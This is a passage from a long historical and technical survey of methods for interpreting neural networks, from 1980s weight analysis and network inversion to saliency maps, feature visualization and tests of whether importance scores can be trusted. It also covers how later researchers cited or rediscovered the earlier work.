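Contributions show how a hidden unit affects the output, but not what a unit in a deep layer responds to in the image. Drawing the unit's weights does not help much either. In the network that Zeiler and Fergus built after studying AlexNet, a first-layer filter has 7 × 7 × 3 = 147 weights, which can be drawn as a small colour picture. A second-layer filter has 5 × 5 weights on each of 96 feature maps, or 2,400 in all, and each applies to a learned feature instead of a pixel.

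Multiplying the weights through the layers can misrepresent what a unit responds to. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are the brightnesses of two pixels, hidden unit P computes max(0, x₁ − x₂), hidden unit Q computes max(0, x₂ − x₁), and a unit in the next layer adds them. That unit responds to any difference between the two pixels. But P's weights are (1, −1) and Q's are (−1, 1), so they sum to (0, 0) and the picture is blank. The input gradient is (1, −1) if the first pixel is brighter and (−1, 1) if the second is, and no single weight picture can show both.

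Zeiler and Fergus noted that displaying features was common practice but mostly limited to the first layer. They also objected that activation maximization shows a unit's best input but not how far the input can vary before the unit stops responding. An earlier group had tried to measure this from the curvature of the unit's response around the best input, but Zeiler and Fergus considered that approximation too simple for the upper layers.

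### The nine strongest activations

Instead, they ran ImageNet's validation photographs through the network and, for each feature map, kept the nine that activated it most. They printed the nine image patches beside pictures of the structure in each patch that had activated the map. The variety among the nine gives a rough idea of what the map ignores. Second-layer maps responded to corners and combinations of edge and colour, and third-layer maps to textures such as mesh. Some fourth-layer maps responded to dogs' faces or birds' legs, and some fifth-layer maps to whole objects, such as keyboards, in many positions.

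They made the same pictures at several stages of training. The lower layers settled within a few passes through the data, while the upper layers took 40 to 50. DeMetz and Brooks (1993) had similarly followed training with contour plots of the weights between the inputs and the hidden layer, using simulated signals and noise.

Zeiler and Fergus also used the displays to improve AlexNet. By looking at first-layer weights, as researchers had done in 1987, they found that AlexNet's first-layer filters covered very coarse and very fine patterns but little in between. The pictures of its second layer contained artifacts, which they blamed on the large steps with which the first-layer filters move across the image. They reduced the filters from 11 to 7 pixels across and the steps from 4 pixels to 2. The right class was then missing from the network's five guesses for 16.5% of validation photographs,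 down from 18.1% in their copy of AlexNet.

### Projecting an activation back to the pixels

Zeiler and Fergus looked for the structure within a patch using a deconvolutional network, which runs the original network's layers in reverse. The analyst picks one activation, sets all the others in its layer to zero, and repeats three steps until the signal reaches the pixels.

1. Unpooling reverses max pooling, which keeps only the largest activation in each small neighbourhood. The network records where the largest one was, and the signal returns to that position.
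2. Rectification sets negative signals to zero.
3. Filtering applies the layer's own filters, flipped vertically and horizontally.

Simonyan and colleagues compared these steps with backpropagation of the input gradient. The gradient of a convolution is also a convolution with the flipped filter. The gradient of max pooling also goes only to the position of the largest activation. The two procedures differ at rectified units, which compute max(0, x). If R is the signal coming down from the layer above, then

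- the gradient passes R on where x > 0, that is, where the unit was active
- deconvolution passes R on where R > 0, whether or not the unit was active.

In a hypothetical example, four rectified units feed into the chosen unit, and the signal passed back to each one is the weight of its connection to the chosen unit.

| Unit | x on the way up | Signal on the way down | Gradient passes | Deconvolution passes |
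|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| B | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| C | −1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| D | −2 | −0.3 | 0 | 0 |

The chosen unit's total is 2 × 1.0 − 1 × 0.5 = 1.5. Deconvolution leaves out B, which lowered the total, and includes C, which was off and contributed nothing. The result therefore doesn't strictly show what caused the activation, although Zeiler and Fergus described it that way. Their occlusion test did show that the pictured regions matter.

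Zeiler and Fergus recognized the similarity to backpropagation in the 2014 version of their paper. They noted that deconvolution also differs by skipping the network's contrast normalization steps. It starts from the activation instead of 1, too, but this only multiplies the picture by a constant. They had tried the gradient's rule for rectified units and rejected it because the pictures were "significantly less clear". Clarity is a doubtful reason to prefer a rule, since a clear picture can misrepresent the network. Simonyan and colleagues considered the gradient more general because it works for units in any layer, including the class scores.

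### Watching a network respond

Plaut and Hinton printed the activity of all 80 units in their tone network for a number of examples. The pictures showed that most hidden units were firmly off for any one example, and that both outputs were partly active in difficult cases. Yosinski and colleagues wrote a program that does the same live for a network much like AlexNet, showing the activations in any layer while the user moves objects in front of a camera. The fifth layer has 256 channels (their word for feature maps) of 13 × 13 activations, or 43,264 numbers, which the program displays as 256 small grey images. For a selected channel, it also shows the nine training images that activate the channel most strongly, their deconvolutions and some optimized images.

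One fifth-layer channel responded to faces, although none of the 1,000 classes is "face". The nine images that activated it most all showed human faces, but it also responded to a cat and to lions. The nine images that most activated another channel showed dogs' faces, but it also responded to flowers on a blanket, which was not apparent from those nine.

Nine images are only 0.018% of the 50,000 validation photographs that Zeiler and Fergus used, and they show only the unit's strongest responses. Weaker responses can matter just as much to the next layer, because they are all that most photographs produce.

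### One unit or a pattern over many

Researchers in the 1980s knew that a single unit might not mean anything by itself. In their 1988 chapter, Sejnowski and Rosenberg described two extremes for how the brain might represent items. Each item could have its own neuron, called a grandmother cell, or a large share of the neurons in an area could take part in representing every item. They thought the truth almost certainly lay in between.

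Most of these researchers tended to explain artificial networks through patterns of activity over many units, which they called distributed representations. *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text* (Sejnowski and Rosenberg, 1987) described what NETtalk had learned as shared among many units. Sejnowski and Rosenberg grouped activity patterns across the whole hidden layer by similarity, and the groups separated vowels from consonants. Lockery, Fang and Sejnowski (1989) trained a model of the reflex that bends a leech's body away from a touch. Its hidden units developed properties like those of the leech's own neurons, and both supported a distributed representation.

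Researchers interpreted single units when a network had few of them and they happened to be interpretable, as in the family tree network. Plaut and Hinton's two networks had the same training procedure and a similar structure, but only one developed recognizable detectors. Whether single units can be interpreted therefore depends at least partly on the task.

The displays of 2013 to 2015 mostly examined one feature map at a time. Zeiler and Fergus acknowledged that theirs could not show the joint activity of a layer. Yosinski and colleagues had expected distributed representations throughout and were surprised to find what looked like separate detectors for text, flowers, fruit and faces in the fourth and fifth layers. But a unit can look like a detector and still depend on others. Suppose one channel has an activation of 1.0 for dogs and 0.6 for flowers, and a second has 0 for dogs and 0.6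 for flowers. The next layer can subtract the second from the first and get 1.0 for dogs and 0 for flowers, so the pair identifies dogs better than either channel alone.

Christian Szegedy and colleagues had already challenged the focus on single units in their 2013 paper on adversarial examples. They collected the images that most strongly activated single units and those that most strongly activated random weighted combinations of units in the same layer. The images for a random combination seemed to have as much in common as the images for a single unit. They concluded that the meaning lies in the layer's activations as a whole, not in individual units. The comparison relied on people looking at a few top images, so it cannot rule out that some units are special. But it shows that a coherent set of top images is poor evidence that a unit is the right thing to study.

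Partly for this reason, later researchers adopted sparse autoencoders to look for meaningful combinations of units instead of assuming that each unit has a meaning. They usually interpret each combination by looking at the inputs that activate it most.

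## Early and later tests of whether importance scores can be trusted

Unlike Plaut and Hinton, analysts with real data seldom have a known answer to check importance scores against. The scoring methods described so far also give results even for a network that has learned nothing. By 2002, researchers in several fields had developed ways to test importance scores. Deep learning researchers began testing saliency maps systematically around 2018, and some of their tests closely resemble the older ones.

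### Training the same network again

Training starts from random weights, so two networks with the same design and data end up with different weights, and an input's score can differ between them. Correlated inputs make this worse. For example, if two inputs always have the same value and the desired output is also that value, one network can predict it perfectly from the first input and another from the second, so the two networks can give the same input different scores.

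| Network | Derivative for x₁ | Derivative for x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| y = x₁ | 1 | 0 |
| y = x₂ | 0 | 1 |
| y = 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ | 0.5 | 0.5 |

An analyst who trained only the first network would report that x₂ doesn't matter, which is true of that network but not of the data.

Ruck had obtained the same weighting of inputs from two training algorithms. Sumrell (1996), in *An Investigation of Preliminary Feature Screening Using Signal-to-Noise Ratios*, ran a larger check at the same Air Force institute. Sumrell trained 27 versions of a network ten times each from different random starts, using three settings each for the number of hidden units, the learning rate and the momentum (how far each update continues the previous one), and compared the rankings of the inputs. The results were consistent across versions. But the two test problems, Fisher's irises and exclusive or, have only a handful of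 inputs, so this is weak evidence about larger networks.

Statisticians had a general tool for measuring such variation, the bootstrap. It draws many new datasets at random from the original one, allowing repeats, and runs the whole analysis on each. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the original result was. Tibshirani (1996), in *A Comparison of Some Error Estimates for Neural Network Models*, found that the bootstrap gave the best standard errors for a network's predictions, partly because it captures the effect of the starting weights, which a formula using the Hessian of one trained network cannot. Baxt and White (1995), in *Bootstrapping Confidence Intervals for Clinical Input Variable Effects*, had already applied the bootstrap to importance scores, for a network like the one Baxt used to diagnose heart attacks.

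In 2023, Ann-Christin Woerl and colleagues published the later counterpart, *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*. They found that the gradient maps of image networks vary considerably with the starting weights, and that averaging over many trained networks removes the resulting artefacts. Anyone who knew Tibshirani's result would have expected the first finding. Deep learning researchers probably neglected his result more because of the computing time than because nobody knew it. Han and colleagues needed 75 hours to train AlexNet in 2015, so training it 30 times would have taken them 94 days.

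The variation also matters less for some purposes. Someone who wants to know why one particular network called a photograph a dog doesn't need scores that hold for other networks, unlike someone who wants to learn about the brain or heart attacks.

### An input known to be useless

Importance scores can rank inputs even when none of them is useful. Belue came close to this situation in the 1992 thesis *Multilayer Perceptrons for Classification*, when trying to predict which Air Force pilots would leave the service. None of the methods could do so accurately for individual pilots. For the thesis's other problem, which concerned armour-piercing projectiles, Belue showed how to find the inputs that were no more significant than noise. Without them, the network trained faster and made smaller errors.

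Belue and Kenneth Bauer later published the method, because analysts had been deciding subjectively where to cut off a ranking. Sumrell gives the steps, which are roughly these:

1. Add an input that consists of random noise.
2. Train the network and score every input, either with Ruck's derivatives or by adding up its squared weights.
3. Repeat this at least 30 times, each time with new starting weights and a new division into training and test data.
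4. Compute an upper confidence limit for the average score of the noise input.
5. Keep the inputs whose average score is above the limit, and retrain.

Suppose the noise input's score averages 0.10 over 30 trainings, with a standard deviation of 0.03. The standard error of the average is 0.03/√30 = 0.0055, and the 95% limit is 0.109, so an input that averages 0.12 stays in. With the same average and standard deviation over three trainings, the limit would be 0.151 and that input would be removed.

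The limit falls as the number of trainings grows, because it applies to the noise input's average. With 1,000 trainings it would be 0.102, and almost any difference from noise would count. Jean Steppe, who developed a related procedure with Bauer, warned that an input with little effect on accuracy may still differ significantly from noise.

Their procedure requires training the network at least ten times. For each training, the analyst subtracts the noise input's score from every other input's score, which removes any variation that affects both alike. A t-test then checks whether each input's average difference is above zero. Because many tests would produce some false alarms, the procedure applies the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of inputs tested. With four such inputs and an overall rate of 5%, each test must meet the 1.25% level.

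This early result does not carry over well to photographs. With 50,176 pixels, each test would have to meet a significance level of about one in a million. More importantly, the tests average each input's score over the whole dataset, but the same pixel shows different things in different photographs. A convolutional network would also apply the same filters to a noise pixel as to every other pixel, so it could not learn to ignore that pixel as it can a useless variable. Deep learning researchers did later adapt the idea of comparing scores with a meaningless standard.

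### Shuffling the answers

In 2002 the ecologists Julian Olden and Donald Jackson proposed a different baseline. They kept all the inputs but shuffled the desired outputs among the cases, so a network trained on the shuffled data could learn only chance patterns. Repeating this many times shows how high an input can score by chance.

Kingston, Maier and Lambert, in *Understanding the Mechanisms Modelled by Artificial Neural Networks for Hydrological Prediction*, tried a variation of this test on artificial data. They generated a series in which each value is 0.3 times the previous value, minus 0.6 times the value four steps back, minus 0.5 times the value nine steps back, plus noise. They gave a network the last 15 values and five hidden units, and scored input i by its overall connection weight:

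C_i = Σ_j v_j w_ji

This is the input gradient of a network with one hidden layer, without the slopes g′(a_j). They kept an input only if its score was higher than in 95% of the networks trained on shuffled answers, then repeated the procedure on the smaller network. They tested the hidden units in a similar way.

After seven rounds with ordinary backpropagation, the network had exactly the three correct inputs and no hidden units, as is right for a linear series. The final weights were 0.27, −0.69 and −0.57. A training method that searches from many starting points at once needed four rounds.

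They also compared two networks from different stages of the procedure.

| | Three inputs, no hidden units | 15 inputs, two hidden units |
|---|---|---|
| Error on noisy data | 0.544 | 0.542 |
| Score, one step back | 0.315 | 0.871 |
| Score, four steps back | −0.680 | −1.344 |
| Score, nine steps back | −0.555 | −0.987 |
| Score, 12 steps back | – | 3.498 |
| Score, 13 steps back | – | 3.530 |

The larger network had a slightly lower error, but its two highest scores belonged to irrelevant inputs. Kingston and colleagues concluded that it had learned the wrong relationship, and that a low error does not show that a network has learned the right one. But they also reported that the two networks' outputs almost coincided when plotted, so the problem may lie partly in the score itself. If a hidden unit is on the flat part of its activation curve for most cases, its inputs can have large connection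 weights but almost no effect.

Deep learning researchers ran nearly the same experiment 16 years after Olden and Jackson. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks until they had memorized more than 95% of the shuffled labels. They then compared these networks' saliency maps with those of normally trained networks. If a method gives much the same map for both, its maps cannot show what the normal network learned about the classes.

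Olden and Jackson relied on the importance score to test the inputs, whereas Adebayo and colleagues used the shuffled labels to test the scoring method itself. The early procedure was well known in ecology and hydrology, and the only obstacle to using it on image networks is the computation needed to train each one many times. But to answer the later question, it would have had to test the scoring method instead of the inputs.

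Adebayo and colleagues' other test has no close precedent among the early ones. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time from the top down, and checked whether the maps changed. Plain gradient maps changed, but maps from guided backpropagation, a 2014 method, hardly changed when the upper layers were randomized. Guided backpropagation combines the rules of the gradient and of deconvolution, so it passes a signal back through a rectified unit only if the unit was active and the signal is positive. Its maps look sharp, but they seem to reflect the edges in the photograph much more than how the network uses those edges.

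Testing importance scores by randomizing the network's weights would have been of little use in the 1990s. The formula for the input gradient contains every weight that affects the output, so randomizing the weights is bound to change the gradient. The test became useful when researchers began altering the backward pass to get clearer pictures, as Zeiler and Fergus did.

Failing the test is more informative than passing it. In 2023 Alexander Binder and colleagues pointed out that noisy, uninformative maps easily score high on such tests because they differ from one another anyway. They also showed that part of a map should remain when the upper layers are randomized, because strongly active units in the lower layers tend to keep a strong influence on the output.

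### Data with known answers

Zurada, Malinowski and Cloete tested their derivative scores on artificial data in 1994, but such tests were far from standard. A 2003 comparison of eight scoring methods, published in *Ecological Modelling*, used real ecological data, for which nobody knew the true importance of the variables. Olden, Joy and Death (2004), in *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance*, repeated the comparison on simulated data. The overall connection weight did best, with an average similarity of 0.92 between the true and estimated rankings. The other methods scored between 0.28 and 0.74, and Garson's algorithm, the method ecologists used most, scored lowest.

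Garson's algorithm, from 1991, also multiplies the weights into and out of each hidden unit, but ignores their signs. It divides the credit for each hidden unit among the inputs in proportion to these products, then adds up each input's shares. Kingston and colleagues explain that if an input raises the output through one hidden unit and lowers it through another, the two effects should cancel, but Garson's algorithm adds them together.

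In the crop network, however, it is the connection weight that goes wrong.

| Score | Rainfall | Fertiliser |
|---|---|---|
| Garson's algorithm | 67% | 33% |
| Overall connection weight | 4 − 4 = 0 | 2 |
| Mean absolute derivative | 0.619 | 0.429 |

Rainfall's positive and negative effects come from hidden units that respond to different amounts of rain, so they don't cancel out on either a dry farm or a wet one. The connection weight method's success in 2004 therefore probably depends on the kind of relationships in the simulated data, and may not extend to data with other kinds.

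The same limit applies to later versions of the test. In 2019 Mengjiao Yang and Been Kim pasted objects into photographs of scenes, then trained some networks to name the object and others to name the scene. They could then check whether a method gave the object more importance in the networks trained to name it. This is a sound way to catch a bad method, but few real photographs separate so neatly into an object and a background.

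Warren Sarle of the software company SAS was sceptical of the whole literature. In the late 1990s he maintained a list of frequently asked questions for the main newsgroup on neural networks. One question was how to measure the importance of inputs, and he wrote a separate guide because the answer was too long for the list. He also linked to another researcher's bibliography with the advice "don't believe everything you read in those papers".

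Years after Sarle's guide appeared, a SAS user, rboire, asked on the company's forum about ranking inputs by the total size of the weights leaving each one. Wendy Czika, a SAS employee, replied that completely different sets of weights can produce the same model, and linked to the guide. For example, fertiliser has 20% of the total weight on the inputs in the crop network. If an analyst splits fertiliser's hidden unit into ten copies by Plaut and Hinton's procedure, its share rises to 71% and the predictions don't change.

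Another employee, Brett Wujek, said that the only real way to follow an input's effect through the network was a very complicated application of the chain rule, and suggested training a decision tree to imitate the network instead. This calculation is the input gradient, which one backward pass computes. So people at the company still knew the warning about weights, but apparently did not think of the derivative scores of the 1990s as a practical alternative.

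### Removing inputs and retraining

Sarle also notes that redundant inputs do little harm as long as new cases show the same pattern of redundancy as the training data. Otherwise the network has to extrapolate, which "will rarely work well". An analyst who removes only one of two correlated inputs breaks this pattern.

Retraining the network without the input avoids the problem. Mørch and colleagues had defined saliency this way, although they didn't compute it, and Romero and Sopena showed that retraining leads to better choices of inputs. In *Assessing the importance of features for multi-layer perceptrons* (1998), Egmont-Petersen, Talmon and colleagues proved that their measures, which use the existing network, give a lower bound on how often a rebuilt classifier could be correct without the input. Scores from a fixed network can thus exaggerate the loss from removing an input, as in the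 example of two voxels that always agree.

In 2018, Sara Hooker and colleagues released a test for saliency maps called remove and retrain, which they published the following year in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They ranked the pixels of every image by a saliency method and replaced the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average colour. Then they trained a new network on the altered images and measured its accuracy. A good ranking should make accuracy fall quickly. They trained five networks for each condition, so testing one method on one dataset took 25 trainings, and they used three datasets, including ImageNet.

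For comparison, they also removed pixels at random. With 90% of the pixels gone, a network trained on normal ImageNet photographs was right less than 1% of the time. A network retrained on images altered this way was right about 64% of the time, compared with about 77% for complete photographs. So most of the first network's drop in accuracy came from the images being unfamiliar, not from the missing information.

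The rankings by plain gradients, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients did no better than the random ranking, and sometimes did worse. Two methods that add noise to the image many times did clearly better; one averages the squared gradients and the other takes the variance of the gradients. Like Belue and Bauer's noise input, the random ranking is a baseline for what a meaningless score would achieve.

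The poor results are harder to interpret for someone who wants to explain an existing network. If a network relies equally on two identical inputs, its gradients correctly reflect this, but a network retrained without one of them loses no accuracy, so the ranking looks worthless. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are similar enough for this to happen. Remove and retrain therefore tests whether a method finds information that the rest of the image lacks, which is useful to an engineer choosing inputs but is weaker evidence about which pixels the original network used.

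In 2022 Yao Rong and colleagues showed that the pattern of removed pixels may itself contain information about the class, as a dog-shaped hole in a photograph would. A very accurate ranking could therefore keep the retrained network's accuracy high. The replacement colour also matters, as Picard and colleagues found for removal without retraining.

Before 2018, retraining without an input was already a known but seldom used step in choosing variables. Hooker and colleagues added the random control and applied the test to whole saliency methods, at a scale that was not feasible in the 1990s.

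Correlated inputs remain difficult even for ordinary tables of data. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) compares scores based on Shapley values, permutation, and accumulated local effects. Permutation shuffles one input among the cases and measures the effect. Accumulated local effects divides an input's range into short intervals. For the real cases in each interval, it moves the input from one end of the interval to the other and averages the change in the output. The three scores gave similar rankings when correlations were mild, but accumulated local effects gave more reliable rankings when correlations were strong, and it takes far less computation.

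Ruck's 1990 procedure also varied one input at a time, but across its whole range, which creates unrealistic combinations of values. Varying the input only over short intervals mostly avoids this problem.

### Two halves of a brain-scan dataset

Researchers in neuroimaging had to judge maps with tens of thousands of scores, and could not know the correct map for a real brain. In 2002 Stephen Strother and colleagues introduced a framework called NPAIRS in *The Quantitative Evaluation of Functional Neuroimaging Experiments*. It uses real scans where earlier evaluations had relied on simulations, and works roughly as follows:

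1. Divide the subjects at random into two halves and train a model on each.
2. Use each model to predict the task in the other half's scans. The accuracy measures prediction.
3. Make a map from each model and correlate the two maps over all voxels. The correlation measures reproducibility.
4. Repeat with many different divisions.

The two maps also show how much noise each score contains. Suppose both maps have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.6. For a voxel with scores m₁ and m₂, the shared signal is (m₁ + m₂)/√2. The noise level is the standard deviation of (m₁ − m₂)/√2 over all voxels, which is √(1 − 0.6) = 0.63. A voxel with scores of 2 and 1 has a signal of 2.12, or 3.4 times the noise. A voxel with scores of 2 and −1 looks just as bright on the first map, but its signal is 1.1 times the noise.

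Reproducibility alone would be a poor goal, because a method that always draws the same map, whatever the data, is perfectly reproducible. *Computational Statistics in Neuroimaging* notes that any measure of similarity between maps from independent datasets has an unknown bias, and describes NPAIRS as a way to combine such a measure with prediction. *The evaluation of preprocessing choices in single-subject BOLD fMRI* used both reproducibility and prediction to compare ways of preparing functional MRI scans, and treated every preparation step as part of the model.

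Hansen and Rieger argue that deep learning researchers could have adopted these tools. They distinguish two reasons why an importance map may not be unique. The data vary randomly, which split halves measure, and different explanation methods give different maps. Neuroimaging researchers had also addressed the differences between methods. A 1999 study compared nine methods on the same problem, and in 2001 Hansen and colleagues published a way to put maps from different methods on a common scale, so that an analyst can average them and see where they disagree.

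Their argument is strongest for split halves. An analyst can train two networks on separate halves of ImageNet and compare their maps of the same photograph, even though photographs have no common anatomy. This takes two training runs, compared with Belue and Bauer's 30. The method was already published and practical, and it would have worked on deep image networks with little change. It was known in neuroimaging, but most people who used saliency maps after 2013 had no particular reason to read that literature.

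Still, comparing split halves would not have exposed the fault in guided backpropagation, whose maps depend little on the model. The networks trained on each half could both be accurate and their maps could show the same edges, so the method would do well on prediction and reproducibility. For the linear models common in brain imaging, the map often consists of the model's own weights, so it necessarily depends on the model. Adebayo and colleagues therefore used random weights to test for a fault that the older maps seldom had.

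A map can pass all these tests and still mislead a neuroscientist by highlighting a part of the brain that does not respond to the task. Hansen and Rieger point out that correlated noise can cause this problem, which came up first in neuroimaging and later in deep networks. Suppose voxel 1 contains a task signal plus noise, and voxel 2 contains only the same noise. The best network computes x₁ − x₂, which recovers the signal exactly. The derivative for voxel 2 is −1, as large in magnitude as the one for voxel 1. This derivative would be the same in both halves of the data and would change if the weights were random. Removing voxel 2 and retraining would also make the predictions worse.

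## Who cited whom, and what that shows about continuity

Hansen and Rieger suggest that deep learning researchers overlooked so much older work because very active fields often become "somewhat myopic", with so much new work to read that little time remains for other fields or for the past. Reference lists allow a partial check on this explanation. They show how far back researchers looked and which earlier work they credited, but a missing citation does not prove that a researcher was unaware of the work.

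### Seven reference lists

Five of the papers in the table below introduced or adapted the main methods of the second period. Two others came slightly later. In *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, Dosovitskiy and Brox trained one network to turn another's activations back into images. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) is a tutorial that covers activation maximization and sensitivity analysis. Ages are measured back from the year beside each paper. The last column gives the number of works from 1986 to 1999 that each paper cites for analysing or inverting neural networks.

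| Paper | References | Oldest | Median age in years | More than ten years old | Early work on analysing networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erhan and colleagues, 2009 | 18 | 1996 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Baehrens and colleagues, 2009 | 39 | 1936 | 4 | 10 | 2 |
| Simonyan and colleagues, 2013 | 13 | 1998 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Zeiler and Fergus, 2014 | 29 | 1989 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2014 | 37 | 1986 | 5 | 9 | 6 |
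| Dosovitskiy and Brox, 2016 | 28 | 1986 | 5.5 | 10 | 6 |
| Montavon and colleagues, 2017 | 56 | 1986 | 3 | 7 | 0 |

The ages leave out one undated entry in Mahendran and Vedaldi's list.

Some of the old references are for data or network designs rather than methods of analysis. The 1936 entry is Ronald Fisher's paper on irises, which supplied a dataset, and the 1996 entry supplied photographs of natural scenes. Simonyan and colleagues' paper made saliency maps well known, and Zeiler and Fergus's paper did the same for occlusion. The only references from before 2000 in either paper are to work by LeCun and colleagues on convolutional networks, so both groups credited the 1980s and 1990s for the kind of network they studied, but not for any way of studying it.

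Erhan and colleagues cite the most recent work overall. Of the 18 entries in their reference list, 16 date from 2006 or later, and six have Erhan or one of his three colleagues as an author. Their introduction also starts in 2006, with the discovery of an efficient way to train networks with many densely connected layers. Someone who thinks the subject began then would see a 1989 paper about networks with one hidden layer as part of a different subject.

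### A claim to be new

Erhan and colleagues wrote that activation maximization was new "to the best of our knowledge", and they made the same claim for sampling inputs from a generative network while holding one unit on. They credited their third method, which adds up the filters of the layer below, to a paper Honglak Lee and colleagues had published the year before. Because they gave credit where they knew of a source, their claim is better evidence that they knew of no precedent than a missing citation would be.

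Even so, at least one of the four may have heard of network inversion. Bengio had worked on neural networks in the 1990s, and could have known about searches for an input that produces a chosen output without connecting them with a search for the input that most strongly activates a hidden unit. The paper was a technical report from the University of Montreal, so there may have been no reviewer to point out the connection.

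Erhan and colleagues also missed a more recent precedent, a 2006 paper by Pietro Berkes and Laurenz Wiskott, which the 2017 tutorial cites alongside theirs when it introduces activation maximization. Berkes and Wiskott studied units that compute quadratic functions, which makes it much easier to find the input that activates a unit most. Their paper was only three years old and had appeared in *Neural Computation*, a journal that Erhan and colleagues cite twice. Erhan and colleagues probably overlooked it because its work on models of the visual cortex seemed to belong to neuroscience.

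The two citations of that journal need a correction to the impression they give: both are to papers by Hinton on training.

 They may have followed the journal for new ways to train networks and not for ways to analyse single units.

### How the inversion papers came back

Andrea Vedaldi co-wrote the saliency map paper, which appeared in December 2013 and contained no reference to network inversion. About a year later, Mahendran and Vedaldi cited five inversion papers published between 1986 and 1999, along with Christopher Bishop's 1995 textbook. They wrote that the problem "received significant attention in the past" and credited Williams where they defined it. They said their method differed from the early algorithms because it used image priors and was applied to deep networks of the time. A comparison of the formulas largely supports this account.

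Mahendran and Vedaldi also noted that one could use the same objective to search for images that excite selected units, as Erhan and colleagues and Simonyan and colleagues had done. They thus discussed the work of 1986 and the work of 2009 together, but did not say that one had repeated the other.

Vedaldi may have found the early literature during that year, or may have known it already and thought it irrelevant to class images. The papers were easy to find for someone who called the problem inversion, because all five have "inverting", "inversion" or "inverse" in their titles. A search for "saliency map" or "activation maximization" would have found none of them.

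Dosovitskiy and Brox cite the same five papers and the same textbook. They also cite Mahendran and Vedaldi and may have taken part of the list from them, so their citations are weaker evidence that they had read the early work closely. But they did build on one old idea, which was to train a second network to invert the first. Bishop had discussed this, and Lu and colleagues noted in 1999 that he had analysed what goes wrong. Many inputs can give the same output, and a network trained on squared error learns their average. For example, if −1 and 1 both give an output of 1, the second network returns 0, for which the first network may give a quite different output.

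Dosovitskiy and Brox used a second network to produce roughly the average of all the natural images that could have caused a given set of activations. This average is sharp where the activations determine the image and blurred elsewhere. Dosovitskiy and Brox could recover an image's colours and the rough position of its objects even from AlexNet's 1,000 class scores.

In the June 2017 preprint of their tutorial, Montavon and colleagues introduced sensitivity analysis without a reference. They said that scientists had regularly used it, for instance in medical diagnosis and ecology, and that others had "more recently" applied it to image networks, so they were already treating the saliency map as a new use of an established method. The journal version, *Methods for interpreting and understanding deep neural networks* (2018), went online that October with three references where it introduces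 the method, including a 1994 conference paper by Zurada, Malinowski and Cloete. A reviewer or a reader may have suggested the 1994 paper. Researchers in neuroimaging had been citing Zurada since at least 2012.

### Reinvention in the 1980s

Researchers were already reinventing each other's methods when the work of the 1980s was still recent. In August 1992 Todd Jochem of Carnegie Mellon University asked a newsgroup for papers on network inversion. David DeMers of the University of California, San Diego, replied that there had been a fair amount of work on it. He recalled that Michael Dyer and Risto Miikkulainen had used error signals at the input layer, but he could not remember for what purpose.

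Linden then posted a short history of the subject, with a list of 20 publications. The earliest was Williams's 1986 paper, which Linden, writing six years later, placed in "the ancient times of connectionism". According to Linden, others discovered the potential of inversion independently of Williams. The examples in the post, from 1988 and 1989, are work by Miikkulainen and Dyer, who changed the inputs to find good codes for them, and Linden's own work with Kindermann.

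This account comes from Linden, who took part in the work and was an author of half the publications on the list. But Linden was in a good position to know whether the work with Kindermann had started from Williams's paper, and had little to gain by giving Williams priority. Lu and colleagues later wrote in a journal that Williams introduced the algorithm and that Linden and Kindermann "independently rediscovered" it, which matches Linden's account.

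Engineers who built controllers used the same gradient for another purpose. They trained one network to predict the result of an action, computed how the error in the result changed with the action, and used that gradient to train a second network to choose actions. Linden refers to such work by Jordan and Rumelhart, by Nguyen and Widrow, and by Werbos, and to a closely related paper from 1987. Within about four years of the 1986 backpropagation paper, several groups had backpropagated gradients to a network's inputs for at least three reasons.

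The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1961 that several people normally make a scientific discovery independently, because the discovery becomes likely once the necessary knowledge and tools are available. In many of the cases he collected, the discoveries were ten or more years apart. Inversion fits this account well, as backpropagation supplied nearly everything it needed. On Merton's view, its repetition in 2009 needs no special explanation, since new researchers had the same tool and a similar question.

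The long delay in connecting the two discoveries needs explaining. Linden found Williams's paper within a few years, and by 1992 anyone could get the list by asking the newsgroup. Yet nobody seems to have published the connection between inversion and activation maximization until five years after Erhan and colleagues' report.

### How far back papers usually look

The seven lists have 219 dated entries, of which 40, or 18%, are more than ten years old. Larger studies have found similar shares. In 2023 Janvijay Singh and colleagues examined about 71,500 papers on natural language processing, a neighbouring field, and found that about 17% of the works cited were more than ten years old and about 62% were from the previous five years.

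The share of references more than ten years old varies widely around the average. It is 7% (four of 60) across the papers by Erhan and colleagues, Simonyan and colleagues, and Zeiler and Fergus, but 30% (19 of 64) across the two papers on inverting image networks. All five papers came from the same field at nearly the same time, so the field's habits cannot explain the difference.

The timing is also evidence against a general decline in citing older work as the cause. Singh and colleagues found that the median age of citations in language research rose from 1990 until 2014, then fell. If machine learning followed a similar pattern, researchers left out the early analysis methods while their colleagues were citing slightly older work each year.

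A 2025 study by Jan Philip Wahle and colleagues compared 20 fields, using about 240 million papers from 1980 to 2023. Many fields had begun citing newer work. The average age of citations had fallen from its peak by 12.8% in language research and by 5.5% in machine learning. Growth in the number of papers did not seem to be the direct cause, which counts against Hansen and Rieger's suggestion that researchers look back less because they have so much to read.

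A fast-growing field can cite mostly recent papers even if its researchers haven't forgotten the older ones. If a field's total number of papers doubles every two years, only one in 32 is more than ten years old, so researchers who picked their references at random would cite such papers about 3% of the time. Hoa Nguyen and Steffen Eger made a related argument in 2024, after finding that the average age of references in several branches of artificial intelligence had roughly halved in ten years. They attributed the change to how quickly these fields produce new knowledge, not to a bias against old papers. This argument is weaker for neural networks in 2009, because there was already a large literature on them from the 1990s.

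### Too familiar to cite

Merton also described "obliteration by incorporation," in which an idea becomes so widely accepted that people stop naming its source and eventually no longer know it. People rarely cite Newton when they use calculus, and a researcher in 2013 might likewise have seen no need to cite anyone for differentiating a network's output.

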